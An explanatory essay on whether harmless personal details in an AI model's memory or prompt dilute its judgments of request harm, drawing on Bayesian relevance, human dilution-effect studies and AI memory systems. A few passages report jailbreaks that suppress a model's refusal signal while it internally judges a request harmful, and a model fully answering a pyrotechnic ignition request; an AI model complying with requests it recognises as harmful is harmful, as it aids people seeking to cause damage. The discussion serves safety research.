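# Do irrelevant personal details about a user weaken an AI model's harm judgments?

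## What makes a personal detail irrelevant to a harm judgment

People often make weaker predictions when given useless facts alongside useful ones than when given the useful facts alone. Psychologists call this the dilution effect. AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini keep facts about their users and process them together with new requests, including requests they should refuse. If the language models behind these assistants show the same effect, a harmless fact about a user's job or hobbies could lower a model's estimate of how dangerous a request is.

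An assistant's stored notes might describe the user as a project coordinator who likes films, and that user might ask what current, battery and length of wire will reliably ignite a small pyrotechnic charge 25 metres away. Someone preparing a fireworks display or building a bomb could ask this. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) discusses a request like this, which one of OpenAI's models answered in full. The user's description comes from *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, in which Yildirim (2026) placed a short self-description before 176 tasks for AI agents, in harmful and harmless versions. The self-description began "I work as a project coordinator on a small team" and went on to mention reading, films and occasional travel.

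The assistant has to estimate how likely the request is to lead to harm. The likelihood ratio determines whether the job and the films should change that estimate.

### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of a fact is the probability of finding it if the outcome in question is true, divided by the probability of finding it if the outcome is false. Bayes' rule, the theorem that governs how evidence should change a belief, is simplest when one states the belief as odds:

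odds after learning the fact = likelihood ratio × odds before learning it

Lempert's *Modeling Relevance* (1977) uses the rule to explain which evidence should matter to a jury. Suppose the jurors think guilt and innocence are equally likely. They then learn that the culprit left type A blood at the scene, and that the defendant and half of all possible suspects have type A blood. A guilty defendant would certainly match, and an innocent one would match half the time, so the ratio is 2. The odds of guilt rise from 1 to 1 to 2 to 1, which is a probability of 67 percent. Suppose instead they learn that the defendant supports the liberal candidate, as one in ten voters in the town does. If liberals are as likely as anyone else to commit this crime, the probability that the defendant supports that candidate is 0.1 whether he is guilty or innocent, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

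The ignition request works the same way, with invented numbers. Say that one in five people who ask about remote ignition mean harm. This is the base rate, and it gives odds of 1 to 4. The user's wording is of a sort that 48 percent of the harmful askers use and 3 percent of the harmless ones, which makes a ratio of 16. Sixteen times one quarter is 4, so the odds are now 4 to 1 and the probability of harm is 80 percent. Next comes the fondness for films, which 60 percent of both groups share. Its ratio is 1, and the probability is still 80 percent. Ten more facts like it would also leave it at 80. A judge who drifted down to 70 on hearing about the films would be showing the dilution effect. (One who forgot the one-in-five figure and started from even odds would arrive at 94 percent, which is an extreme case of another error, base-rate neglect.)

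The wording here is a *diagnostic detail*, a fact that should change the estimate. The films are a *nondiagnostic detail*.

Even a rare fact is relevant if it is more common among the guilty than the innocent, or the reverse. Lempert imagines an assault case in which one assailant in 500 is a heroin addict. If one non-assailant in 1,000 is an addict, the defendant's addiction doubles the odds of guilt, and if one in 250 is, it halves them. A juror who dismissed the addiction because so few assailants are addicts would be mistaken in both cases. By the same reasoning, we would need to know how common project coordinators are among both bomb-makers and harmless askers to tell whether that job is relevant.

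### Relevance depends on the question

A fact has a likelihood ratio only with respect to some outcome. The advisory committee's note to Rule 401 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, *Test for Relevant Evidence* (2011), similarly states that relevancy is "not an inherent characteristic of any item of evidence". Kidney disease makes some painkillers more dangerous, so it matters when a user asks what dose is safe, but it has no bearing on whether a request for help hiding income from the tax office is harmful. No list of irrelevant facts could therefore be correct for every request.

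Some legal theorists doubt that the likelihood ratio captures relevance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence* reports a counterexample from the legal scholar Ronald Allen. The accused drove to a certain town on a certain day. The prosecution says he went to commit a murder, and the defence says he went to visit his mother. The drive fits both stories equally well, so its ratio is 1, yet courts would admit it. One reply is that evidence can be useful in other ways, such as by helping the court follow the rest of the case. This reply largely applies to AI assistants too. A model may have good reason to know a user's job because it helps pitch an explanation at the right level, even if the job should not affect the model's judgment of whether the request is dangerous.

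The outcome the model has to judge also differs between dangerous requests. With the ignition question, much of the harm depends on what the user intends, so facts about the user can be diagnostic. A licence to run firework displays would lower the odds of harm, if the model could believe it, and an earlier threat against a neighbour would raise them. Working instructions for a nerve agent are dangerous whoever asks for them, because a well-meaning reader can pass them on or lose them. For that request, the model has to estimate whether the text would help somebody do harm, and the text is the same for every sender, so almost any personal detail has a ratio close to 1.

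OpenAI has partly moved its training towards the second kind of question. Yuan and colleagues write that under its older policy, the model refused if the prompt sought advice for wrongdoing. Under the newer policy, the decision depends on whether the response would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action". During training, each response is scored by multiplying its safety score by its helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1, so a plainly unsafe answer scores zero however useful it is. A model that followed this policy perfectly would have little reason to consider the user's job when deciding how much to reveal about ignition circuits. Intent still matters in one case. If a user says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse to give even information that the policy otherwise allows.

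In practice, models' behaviour still varies with apparent intent in ways that are hard to defend. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) keeps the underlying task the same and changes the intent in the prompt from benign to dual-use (open to both legitimate and harmful purposes) to malicious. Some models that looked safe on average behaved inconsistently across the matched versions, and minor paraphrases could flip their behaviour.

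### Details that only seem irrelevant

It is hard to establish that a film hobby is nondiagnostic. Yildirim picked the self-description because it was generic and low in sensitivity, which makes it a sensible control, but nobody has counted how often project coordinators send harmful requests. Suppose people with steady office jobs are slightly rarer among those who mean harm, so that the true likelihood ratio is 0.8. Odds of 4 to 1 then become 3.2 to 1, and the correct probability of harm falls from 80 percent to 76. A model that made this correction would be reasoning well, but an experimenter who had assumed a ratio of 1 would record it as an error. Small shifts are therefore weak evidence of dilution unless the ratio is known.

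How a fact reaches the model can also affect whether it is relevant. Lempert assumes, in a footnote, that the probability of the jury hearing about a fact equals the probability that the fact exists. This often fails for conversations with an assistant, because users choose what to mention. Typing a friendly introduction immediately before asking about ignition is a bit unusual, so the introduction may be evidence about the user's intent even if their job is not. People trying to manipulate the model may do this more or less often than other users. When software inserts a fact from last month's conversation about holiday plans, the fact's presence is much weaker evidence. Self-descriptions in the prompt and stored memories therefore test slightly different things, even when the words are identical.

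The ratio also depends on what else the assistant knows. The user's occasional travel has no obvious bearing on the ignition request, but it would matter if the user had just asked how to get the parts through airport security.

The opposite mistake is to treat an irrelevant fact as evidence, or to give weak evidence too much weight. In Lempert's assault case, a juror who believes that one non-assailant in 10,000 is an addict, when the true figure is one in 1,000, will multiply the odds of guilt by twenty instead of two. Yildirim also tested adding the sentence "I have a mental health condition" to the self-description. Stereotypes of mental illness include dangerousness, and language models have reproduced this stigma. If the sentence changes a model's estimate, the cause could be a false belief about the ratio, without any dilution. The film hobby is a cleaner test because few people have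 stereotypes about film lovers.

### Judgment, refusal and answer

So far we have used the estimate of harm to represent everything the model does. In a real assistant, the harm judgment, the refusal or the content of the answer can change without the others, and most experiments observe only the refusal and the content.

Suppose a model refuses whenever it puts the probability of harm above 50 percent. An irrelevant detail that lowers its estimate from 80 to 70 percent does not change its response, while one that lowers it from 55 to 45 percent turns a refusal into compliance. A detail could also lower the refusal threshold to 30 percent without changing the model's estimates. The model would then refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless.

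There is some evidence that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined the internal activity of chat models at the last token (roughly, word fragment) of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting that closes the user's turn. Activity at the end of the instruction clustered by whether the instruction was harmful, while activity at the end of the prompt clustered by whether the model went on to refuse. The team then shifted the activity for harmless instructions along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction, and asked the model whether the prompt could cause harm. Shifting it along the harmfulness direction changed the reply from "No" to "Certainly", while shifting it along the refusal direction mostly left the reply at "No".

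A reader commenting on the team's online summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* pointed out that answering "No" to a question is different from declining a request, so the refusal direction might encode only a habit of producing refusal-like words. The researchers largely accepted this. The objection weakens the claim about what refusal is in these models, but the harmfulness and refusal directions still had opposite effects on the stated judgment. The summary also reports that some jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards) suppress the refusal signal while the internal harm judgment stays high, so a model can comply with a request that it internally classes as harmful.

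Graders can also use a model's responses to assess separately whether it recognised the harm and whether it withheld help. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026), an audit of models that process both images and text, has an AI judge assess each response once for each question.

| | Withheld the help | Gave the help |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the harm | genuine refusal | informed compliance |
| Missed the harm | blind refusal | deflection |

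A count of refusals includes both those based on a judgment of harm and those made without one. If a personal detail led a model to refuse many of the same requests without judging their harm, its harm judgment would be much worse, but its refusal rate would not change.

The model's answers also vary. Yuan and colleagues train models to choose among a direct answer, a refusal that points to alternatives, and a "safe completion" that stays general and leaves out operational detail. Given the ignition request, GPT-5 withheld the currents and resistances, named the fire-safety standards for professional displays, and offered to draft a checklist for equipment vendors. Whether that counts as a refusal depends on the grader. Yildirim scores refusal separately from how much of the task the agent completed. Using both scores is better than using either alone, but an agent can also fail at a harmful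 task through incompetence, and neither score directly measures the harm judgment.

### How stored facts reach the model

A language model starts each conversation with no record of earlier ones. It can use only those facts about the user that appear in its input, the text it processes before writing a reply. The software around the model therefore saves facts about the user, selects some of them when a request comes in, and adds them to the input alongside the request.

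ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of notes, which the assistant mostly wrote when a user asked it to remember something. OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026) describes the later system, in which a background process draws on many past chats to keep an updated picture of the user. The announcement's sample summary covers work, hobbies, travel interests and community involvement, which is nearly the same as the self-description that Yildirim wrote. Claude saves individual topics during the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, memory is on by default for individual plans as of late 2026, and includes details such as the user's role, projects, and the people and places in their life. Claude leaves out health, religion and politics unless the user opts in, and it never saves criminal history, even on request. The remaining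 details are mostly everyday facts, which probably have ratios close to 1 for most dangerous requests.

OpenAI and Google both describe selecting personal details by whether they could improve a reply. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT does not search a user's history for every response, but looks for context when it is likely to improve one. It can draw on past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail. With Google's *Personal Intelligence*, an optional beta feature of Gemini, the assistant likewise determines whether past chats or data from the user's Google apps could help with an answer. Neither criterion tests whether a detail is relevant to judging harm. A detail selected to improve the reply may therefore be irrelevant to harm, but still be present when the model judges whether to reply at all.

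Systems that select personal details for a model's input can also select irrelevant ones. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), a Google paper, calls this selection process "context packing" and lists its known failures. A user who likes coffee shops and asks for a trip to Australia may get an itinerary built around coffee shops. An email about someone's employment can lead the model to anchor its answers on the fact that the user is a software engineer. These are failures of helpfulness and don't show that harm judgments suffer, but they do show that an incidental fact can enter the input and affect the output when it shouldn't.

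OpenAI selects some facts about users because they are signs of risk, and keeps them apart from ordinary memory. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) introduced these "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of suicide risk or of intent to hurt others. A specially trained model writes them, the system keeps them for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when they bear on a serious safety concern. In OpenAI's internal tests of difficult cases spread over several conversations, the changes improved safe responses by 52 percent for harm to others and 39 percent for suicide and self-harm. ChatGPT still makes limited use of context for safety when the user has switched memory off.

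## Experiments showing that useless facts weaken human predictions

Some of the earliest evidence for dilution comes from experiments with coloured beads, where the likelihood ratio is easy to calculate. Hotaling, Cohen and colleagues (2013), in *Dilution Effects in Perceptual Information Integration*, describe one that the psychologist James Shanteau published in 1975. An experimenter drew beads from one of two boxes, putting each bead back before drawing the next. Box A held 70 percent white beads and 30 percent red, and box B held the reverse. After every two beads, participants estimated the probability that the beads were coming from box A.

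In one condition the beads came out white, white, white, red, white, red. The average estimate was 69.3 percent after two beads, 64.0 percent after four and 60.6 percent after six. If both boxes are equally likely at the start, the correct answer is 84 percent all three times. The first two white beads have a likelihood ratio of (0.7 ÷ 0.3)², or about 5.4. Each later pair of one white and one red bead has a ratio of 1, because the white bead favours box A as strongly as the red bead favours box B. The participants were too cautious after the first two beads, and the next four, which should have changed nothing, made them more cautious. After six beads, the average estimate had lost 45 percent of its initial rise above 50 percent.

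Bead problems have a correct answer, but they are an imperfect model of a user's hobbies. A red bead is evidence for box B, and only the pair as a whole is uninformative, whereas a fondness for films is not evidence in either direction. Both of the later pairs also ended with a red bead, so the estimates of a participant who gave too much weight to the latest bead would also have drifted downwards.

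### Students and patients

Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley named the dilution effect in a 1981 study of descriptions of people, and Zukier followed it with another paper in 1982. Tetlock and Boettger (1989) describe the best-known task from this work in *Accountability*. Participants predicted the grade point average (GPA, usually out of 4 in the United States) of a student who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. They drew strong conclusions from the hours alone, but their predictions became more moderate, sometimes dramatically, when they also learned something irrelevant, such as how many plants the student kept.

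The task requires facts that are irrelevant to grades. Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley used a pretest to choose theirs, and Tetlock and Boettger based their own pretest on it. Forty-five students rated 50 facts about a student and 54 facts about a psychotherapy patient. They gave a fact a plus if, taken by itself, it suggested high grades or, for the patient, child abuse, a minus if it suggested the opposite, and a zero if it was of no value. A fact counted as nondiagnostic only if at least 80 percent of the students rated it zero, and as diagnostic only if at least 80 percent agreed on its direction.

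Following Zukier, Tetlock and Boettger checked whether the chosen nondiagnostic facts might be informative in combination. They showed the facts as a set to 15 people, and the set still seemed uninformative. They also considered whether a fact such as playing a little tennis might suggest an *average* student, which would justify a prediction closer to the middle. Another 40 people rated the facts with this in mind, and more than 80 percent of them still called each one nondiagnostic.

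In the experiment, participants read about a student called Robert, who studied 3 or 31 hours a week, or a patient called David. David either had violent sadomasochistic fantasies and a serious drinking problem, or wanted to adopt a second child and volunteered at a school. Some participants also read nondiagnostic facts. Robert's friends thought him honest, he played tennis or racquetball a few times a month, and he had never dated anyone for more than two months. David had an IQ of 110, had hurt his back skiing and liked telling jokes. Other participants read additional facts that supported or contradicted the diagnostic ones. The instructions gave a default answer for anyone who felt they had no useful information: a GPA of 3.0 for Robert, roughly the average at Berkeley, or the midpoint of an 11-point scale of how likely David was to be a child abuser.

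The table gives the average distance between participants' predictions and that neutral answer. It leaves out the half who expected to explain themselves in an interview, among whom the dilution was larger.

| Facts given | Robert's GPA | David's risk of being an abuser |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic only | 0.575 | 2.35 |
| Diagnostic and nondiagnostic | 0.315 | 1.45 |
| Diagnostic and contradictory | 0.175 | 0.15 |
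| Diagnostic and supporting | 0.67 | 2.65 |

Details about tennis and honesty lowered the predicted grade for the hard-working Robert from roughly 3.6 to 3.3 and raised it for the idle one from roughly 2.4 to 2.7. They removed 45 percent of the effect that study hours had on people's predictions. Details about David's IQ, jokes and skiing accident removed 38 percent of the effect of his fantasies and drinking, or of his good works. Adding supporting facts left the predictions as extreme as before or slightly more so, which shows that a longer description did not by itself cause the weakening.

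Testing both a hard-working and an idle Robert addresses the previous section's objection that a fact which looks irrelevant may have a true likelihood ratio of, say, 0.8. If playing tennis were a mild sign of good or bad grades, it should have moved both predictions in the same direction. Instead, the high prediction fell and the low one rose by similar amounts, which no single likelihood ratio can explain.

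A pretest only measures opinion, and a fact could pass this one even if up to a fifth of the raters thought it informative. Some participants in the experiment clearly did find meaning in the supposedly useless facts. One thought Robert's short relationships showed emotional instability, which would hurt his grades. Another took his cheerfulness as a sign of superficiality, and a third thought his sport showed energy, which would help. Tetlock and Boettger saw much of this among the participants who expected an interview. Such conflicting readings would not on their own pull predictions for both Roberts towards the middle, but they do show that the facts were "nondiagnostic" to the average rater, not to everyone.

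### Which of the two predictions is wrong

A gap between two predictions shows that people are inconsistent, but not which prediction is wrong. The experiment did not compare the predictions with the grades of real students who study 31 hours a week. If study hours explain only a little of the difference in grades, a forecast of 3.3 could be closer to the truth than 3.6, and the irrelevant facts would have corrected an overreaction by accident. *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect* addresses this problem with simple visual stimuli. The researchers asked participants for likelihood ratios so they could assess each judgment on its own as well as compare it with the others. As the title indicates, they attribute the gap to inference, not dilution. In Shanteau's bead task, the extra beads clearly made people's estimates less accurate, because the estimates were already below the correct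 84 percent and the beads moved them further from it.

Research on hiring and admissions can compare predictions with later outcomes. *Using narratives and numbers in performance prediction* (Niessen, Kausel and Neumann, 2022) describes two earlier studies in which people predicted performance less accurately when they had an unstructured interview, or someone's ratings of one, in addition to more valid information (Dana et al., 2013; Kausel et al., 2016). Kausel's team traced the loss to people giving the interview ratings too much weight and the valid information too little. Unstructured interviews have some predictive value, though little, so an ideal judge would have become slightly more accurate with one, or at least no less accurate.

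Niessen and colleagues had 68 psychology students predict the academic success of applicants to their own programme from school grades, an admission test and a personal statement. The researchers told the students that the statement was a poor predictor. The students gave it somewhat more weight when they read it as prose than when they saw it as a rating, but their accuracy did not differ. Every condition included the statement in some form, so the study offers little evidence on whether the students would have done better without it.

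### Auditors and jurors

Auditors assess the risk of fraud as part of their job, and fraud is closer to harm than grades are. *Mitigating the Dilution Effect in Auditors’ Judgments Using a Frequency Response Mode* (Eilifsen, Kochetova and Messier, 2017) reviews the experiments on auditors. In a 1992 study by Hackenbrack, auditors judged how much a company's exposure to fraudulent reporting had changed. Their judgments were less extreme when they saw nondiagnostic evidence along with the diagnostic evidence.

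Hackenbrack's nondiagnostic evidence could be favourable to the company, unfavourable or neutral. When the diagnostic evidence pointed to a rising risk of fraud, the favourable and unfavourable facts weakened the auditors' judgments more than the neutral ones did. A favourable fact might lower a fraud estimate because it makes the company look good, but an unfavourable fact should, if anything, raise it. Because both kinds lowered the estimate, the result is better evidence for dilution than the favourable facts would be alone. When the diagnostic evidence pointed to a falling risk, however, the kind of irrelevant fact made no difference, and Hoffman and Patton found no difference between favourable and unfavourable facts in 1997.

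Experience seems to offer some protection against irrelevant facts. Shelton reported in 1999 that audit managers and partners were less susceptible than senior auditors, who rank below them. But experienced people do not always agree on what is irrelevant. When Eilifsen and colleagues prepared their experiments, they asked seven experienced managers at major accounting firms in Norway to classify 41 fraud-related facts, and the managers disagreed about some of them.

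In one experiment with mock jurors, irrelevant information about a defendant's character, whether positive, negative or neutral, changed their attitude towards the defendant but did not dilute their judgments of guilt. The case contained more diagnostic evidence than earlier dilution studies had supplied, so a follow-up experiment varied the amount. Dilution appeared only when there was little evidence. Neither experiment gave participants a midpoint to default to, so the neutral answer that Tetlock and Boettger suggested to their participants cannot be the whole cause of dilution, although it may have increased the effect.

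### Drug advertisements

The best measurements involving physical harm come from research on prescription drug advertisements. American regulations require these advertisements to mention frequent side effects as well as severe ones, so a listener hears about suicidal thoughts and dry mouth together. Sivanathan and Kakkar (2017), in *The Unintended Consequences of Argument Dilution in Direct to Consumer Drug Advertisements*, tested whether the minor effects make the whole list sound less serious.

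Their first experiment used a real 78-second commercial for the antidepressant Cymbalta. Half of the 804 participants heard all of it, and the other half heard a version three seconds shorter that didn't mention nausea, dry mouth or constipation. Later experiments removed minor side effects from printed material for other drugs, including an invented sleeping pill whose serious side effects were memory loss, depression, severe liver problems and suicidal thoughts. Participants rated severity from 1 to 7. The last column of the table gives the drop in ratings as a number of standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely individual answers spread around their average.

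| Drug and format | Serious effects only | Serious and minor effects | Drop in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cymbalta, audio commercial | 5.62 | 5.43 | 0.17 |
| Lunesta, print advertisement | 4.41 | 4.09 | 0.25 |
| Abilify, one-page fact box | 5.74 | 5.33 | 0.37 |
| Concerta, advertisement text | 5.47 | 5.13 | 0.30 |
| Invented sleeping pill, short text | 5.85 | 5.52 | 0.33 |

Sivanathan and Kakkar pooled these five experiments with a sixth and estimated the drop at 0.285 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.20 to 0.37). Inattention does not explain the drop, because people who heard the full Cymbalta commercial recalled more of the serious side effects than the others did (3.18 against 2.78 on average) and still rated them as less severe.

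Headaches and dry mouth are small additional harms rather than useless facts. A drug that causes liver damage and headaches is worse than one that causes liver damage alone, so severity ratings should have risen slightly, and the error is larger than the observed drop. Ambiguous wording can explain at most part of this result. Someone asked how serious a drug's side effects are might reasonably think the question is about the typical side effect, which does become milder when dry mouth is added to the list. Under that reading, the lower ratings would be correct. But four of the experiments also asked about the overall risk of using the drug, and those ratings fell too, by about 0.3 to 0.4 points. In the Concerta experiment, participants also rated the drug as safer to take when the list included the minor effects.

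Participants' interest in the drugs changed less than their judgments of severity. Sivanathan and Kakkar measured attractiveness by combining answers to three questions, including how likely the participant would be to buy the drug. In three of the experiments, they report no direct difference in this score between the two groups. They did find an indirect effect, in which the milder severity ratings went along with higher attractiveness. Dilution can therefore be easy to detect in people's judgments of harm but hard to detect in what they say they would do.

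### Moral character, products and faces

Of these experiments, the ones in *The Moral Dilution Effect* (2025) come closest to testing how people judge a harmful person. Across four studies with 2,535 participants, people judged the moral character of good and bad actors less extremely when the descriptions included details irrelevant to that character. The effect was more robust for the bad actors, who seemed less bad. The researchers tested whether the details worked by making wrongdoers seem more human, and ruled that out.

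The effect also extends beyond judgments about people. Meyvis and Janiszewski showed in 2002 that obviously irrelevant information about a product can weaken consumers' belief that it will deliver a particular benefit.

Hotaling and colleagues looked for dilution in vision, where researchers usually find that people combine evidence almost optimally. They blended photographs of two men, who represented the imaginary Jones and Smith families, and asked 19 students which family each blended face belonged to. The top and bottom halves of a face could resemble the same man to different degrees. Adding a half that weakly resembled Jones to one that strongly resembled him should have made the students more accurate. Instead, they were less accurate than when they saw the strong half alone, particularly when the experimenters shifted the two halves apart sideways. When both halves were weak, though,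 the students were more accurate with both than with one. The overall test for dilution treated nearly 6,800 trials from just 19 people as independent, so it overstates how certain the result is.

### The replication that found nothing

The dilution effect was well enough established in hiring research that Dalal (2020) estimated how often the people who select job applicants receive nondiagnostic information and suggested ways to limit the damage. But Highhouse, Freier and colleagues (2022) reported in *Failure to replicate the basic dilution effect in performance prediction* that they could not reproduce the effect.

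Highhouse and colleagues returned to the task of predicting a student's GPA and preregistered the study, committing to its design before collecting data. The 796 participants received either diagnostic information alone or the same kind of information plus nondiagnostic facts, such as that the student describes himself as a cheerful person. The diagnostic information pointed to a low GPA for some participants and a high one for others. The researchers found no evidence of dilution in the predictions and concluded that the effect is "not as robust as has been claimed".

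With 796 participants, the study would almost certainly have detected effects as large as Tetlock and Boettger's. If half the participants were in each group, a simple comparison would detect a true difference of 0.3 standard deviations about 99 times in 100, and one of 0.2 about 80 times in 100. Tetlock and Boettger's test statistics imply much larger differences, about 1.1 standard deviations for Robert's grades and 0.7 for David's risk.

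But Tetlock and Boettger's estimates were very imprecise. Each comparison had only 20 people per group, so the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.4 to 1.8 standard deviations for Robert's grades and from about 0.1 to 1.4 for David's risk. Small experiments also tend to exaggerate the effects they find. With groups of this size, a difference must reach about 0.64 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.2, an experiment would have to overestimate it threefold by chance to get a significant result, and journals are much more likely to publish significant results. This probably explains some of the contrast between 1989 and 2022.

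The choice of facts may explain more of the difference. Highhouse's team used stimulus sampling, in which researchers vary the materials so that the result does not depend on one particular set of facts. Tetlock and Boettger used a few selected facts per scenario, reusing those of Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley where possible. In *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, Peters and Rothbart had already argued from two experiments that the original facts produced dilution because they made the student a poorer fit for the category. They also argued that other nondiagnostic facts could leave a prediction unchanged or even strengthen it. A varied set of facts might therefore have no average effect, even if some of them dilute predictions. The dilution effect would then still exist, but one could not predict whether an irrelevant fact would weaken a judgment without knowing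 which fact it was.

*When judging candidate's, less is more* (Seth, 2022), a master's thesis written in response to the failed replication, tested obviously irrelevant facts separately from facts that merely sound relevant. The 145 participants judged the same 15 job candidates in one of three conditions. Adding hobbies, siblings and favourite foods to the useful information had no effect on their judgments. Adding the candidate's self-description and personality traits unrelated to performance changed how participants ranked the candidates and made their judgments of each candidate more variable. With fewer than 50 people per condition, Seth could have missed a small effect of the obviously irrelevant facts. A change in ranking also differs from dilution, which would draw judgments of all the candidates towards the middle. Still, the result offers a plausible reason why obviously useless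 facts might have less effect than the early experiments suggested.

Weak evidence can also raise a rating instead of diluting it. In *Concentrated or Diluted* (2012), adding several mediocre articles to a strong academic CV raised ratings of the candidate's productivity and likelihood of getting tenure, even though respondents said that quality matters more than quantity. A mediocre article adds a little to an academic's output, much as a headache adds a little to a drug's harms, yet people reading drug advertisements rated the total harm lower when minor side effects were added.

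### How large the effect is

Nobody appears to have published a meta-analysis of the whole literature, so any overall figure is a matter of judgment. The pooled estimate of 0.285 covers only one team's experiments, all on side effects that were relevant but minor. The failed replication is the most informative single test of strictly nondiagnostic facts. Assuming a simple comparison of two equal groups, a non-significant result in a sample that size largely rules out an average effect above about 0.3. The newer moral studies support the effect, and because they averaged more than 600 participants each, their results are much less open to doubt than those of experiments with 20 people in a group.

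Irrelevant or weak facts often seem to shift human judgments by 0 to 0.3 standard deviations, depending on the material. The reductions of around 40 percent in the early experiments do not appear typical. It looks well established that dilution occurs under some conditions, but not, as is often assumed, that it occurs whenever useless facts accompany useful ones.

A shift of 0.3 standard deviations can change many decisions when judgments lie close to the cut-off. Suppose people refuse a drug if they rate its side effects above some cut-off, and half would refuse after reading only the serious effects. If the ratings follow a bell curve, lowering them all by 0.3 standard deviations cuts the share who refuse from 50 percent to 38 percent. If 98 percent would refuse after reading only the serious effects, the same shift cuts the share to about 96 percent.

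## Why a useless fact might change a judgment

Some useless facts weaken people's judgments and others do not, so a good explanation of dilution has to account for both. Psychologists have looked for the cause in how people compare a person with a stereotype, how they combine pieces of evidence, and how they interpret what someone chooses to tell them.

### Similarity to the typical case

Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley attributed dilution to a mental shortcut called the representativeness heuristic. People who use it judge how likely someone is to do something by how closely that person resembles their idea of someone who does it. To predict Robert's grades, they compare him with their idea of a failing student or a top student.

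Tetlock and Boettger describe this comparison with a rule from the psychologist Amos Tversky. Two things seem more alike the more features they share, and less alike the more features only one of them has. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each shared feature adds 4 points of similarity and each unshared one subtracts half a point. The Robert who studies three hours a week shares that habit with the image of a failing student, so he scores 4. Four details about his tennis, honesty, cheerfulness and short relationships are not part of that image, so they lower his score to 2. None of them is evidence against poor grades, but they make him a worse match. They also make the Robert who studies 31 hours a worse match for the image of a star pupil, which explains why the two predictions move towards each other.

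The results from participants who expected an interview about their reasoning give this account some support. Among them, the irrelevant details cut the average distance between predictions and the neutral answer by 82 percent, both for Robert's grade (from 0.62 to 0.11) and for David's risk of being an abuser (from 2.55 to 0.45). The reductions among the other participants were about half as large. Caution alone does not explain the difference, because the participants expecting an interview made predictions at least as extreme as everyone else's when they had only the diagnostic facts, and more extreme ones when they had additional supporting facts.

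Tetlock and Boettger also had coders score each participant's written thoughts for complexity, meaning how many interpretations the person considered and how far they connected them. Among people who had read the irrelevant details, those with more complex thoughts made more moderate predictions, with a correlation of −0.46 for both Robert and David. This is consistent with people using the trivia to form an impression that fit any stereotype less well. But complexity explained little of the dilution among participants who did not expect an interview, so complex thinking may increase dilution without being its basic cause.

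The similarity account also needs a limit on which facts count as features of the person. Tetlock and Boettger expected dilution to disappear with facts so remote that nobody could work them into the story, such as methane storms on Jupiter. Hobbies and favourite foods are not that remote, since they are facts about the person. A simple count of unshared features therefore implies that they should dilute judgments of job candidates, but Seth found that they had no effect.

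### How typical the added facts are

Peters and Rothbart offered a version of the similarity account that can handle such exceptions. In their view, a diagnostic fact places a person in a category, such as hard-working students, and people predict behaviour from the category. An added fact then matters if it makes the person a better or worse fit for that category. In an invented example, wearing glasses might fit the stereotype of a hard-working student and riding a motorbike might not, even if neither has anything to do with grades. People who know only how many hours a student studies should then become more confident of high grades if they learn that the student wears glasses, and less confident if they learn that the student rides a motorbike.

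LaBella and Koehler (2004), like Peters and Rothbart, reported that nondiagnostic evidence can strengthen a belief. These results count against any theory in which useless facts always make judgments less extreme.

The account's flexibility is also a weakness, because it can fit almost any result unless someone measures beforehand how typical each fact is. Typical facts may also be of some use. If glasses really are more common among hard-working students, they are weak evidence of hard work and so of good grades. They should stop mattering once we know that Robert studies 31 hours a week, unless we suspect him of exaggerating.

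### Averaging where Bayes' rule multiplies

A different explanation concerns the arithmetic of combining evidence. Bayes' rule multiplies, but many human judgments look more like a weighted average:

J = (w₀s₀ + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) ÷ (w₀ + w₁ + w₂ + …)

Here J is the judgment, and each s is the value one piece of evidence suggests by itself, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each w is the weight the judge gives that piece. The terms s₀ and w₀ are the value and weight of the judge's initial impression, which is usually neutral.

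Suppose the initial impression has a value of 0.5 and a weight of 1. One diagnostic fact with a value of 0.9 and a weight of 3 raises the judgment to (0.5 + 2.7) ÷ 4, or 0.80. Two neutral facts, each with a value of 0.5 and a weight of 0.5, add 0.5 to the numerator and 1 to the denominator, which lowers the judgment to 3.7 ÷ 5, or 0.74. The table continues the example.

| Neutral facts added | Judgment by averaging | Judgment by Bayes' rule |
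|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.59 | 0.80 |

Each neutral fact matters less than the one before, because it is added to a larger total weight. The first lowers the judgment by 3.3 percentage points and the fourth by 1.8. Eight neutral facts remove half of the diagnostic fact's effect.

Averaging also explains why weak supporting evidence can lower a judgment. If the judge at 0.80 learns a fact with a value of 0.6 and a weight of 1, the judgment falls to 0.76, even though the fact supports the same conclusion as the first. Similarly, in the drug advertisements, adding headaches to liver failure made the list seem less serious. A second fact as strong as the first would raise the judgment to 0.84, which fits Tetlock and Boettger's finding that adding supporting facts made predictions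 slightly more extreme.

We can roughly check the formula against Shanteau's bead experiment. If we choose the weights to match the first two average estimates, the formula predicts 61.0 percent for the third, close to the actual 60.6. Assuming instead that each uninformative pair removes a fixed fraction of the remaining confidence gives 60.2 percent, which is equally close.

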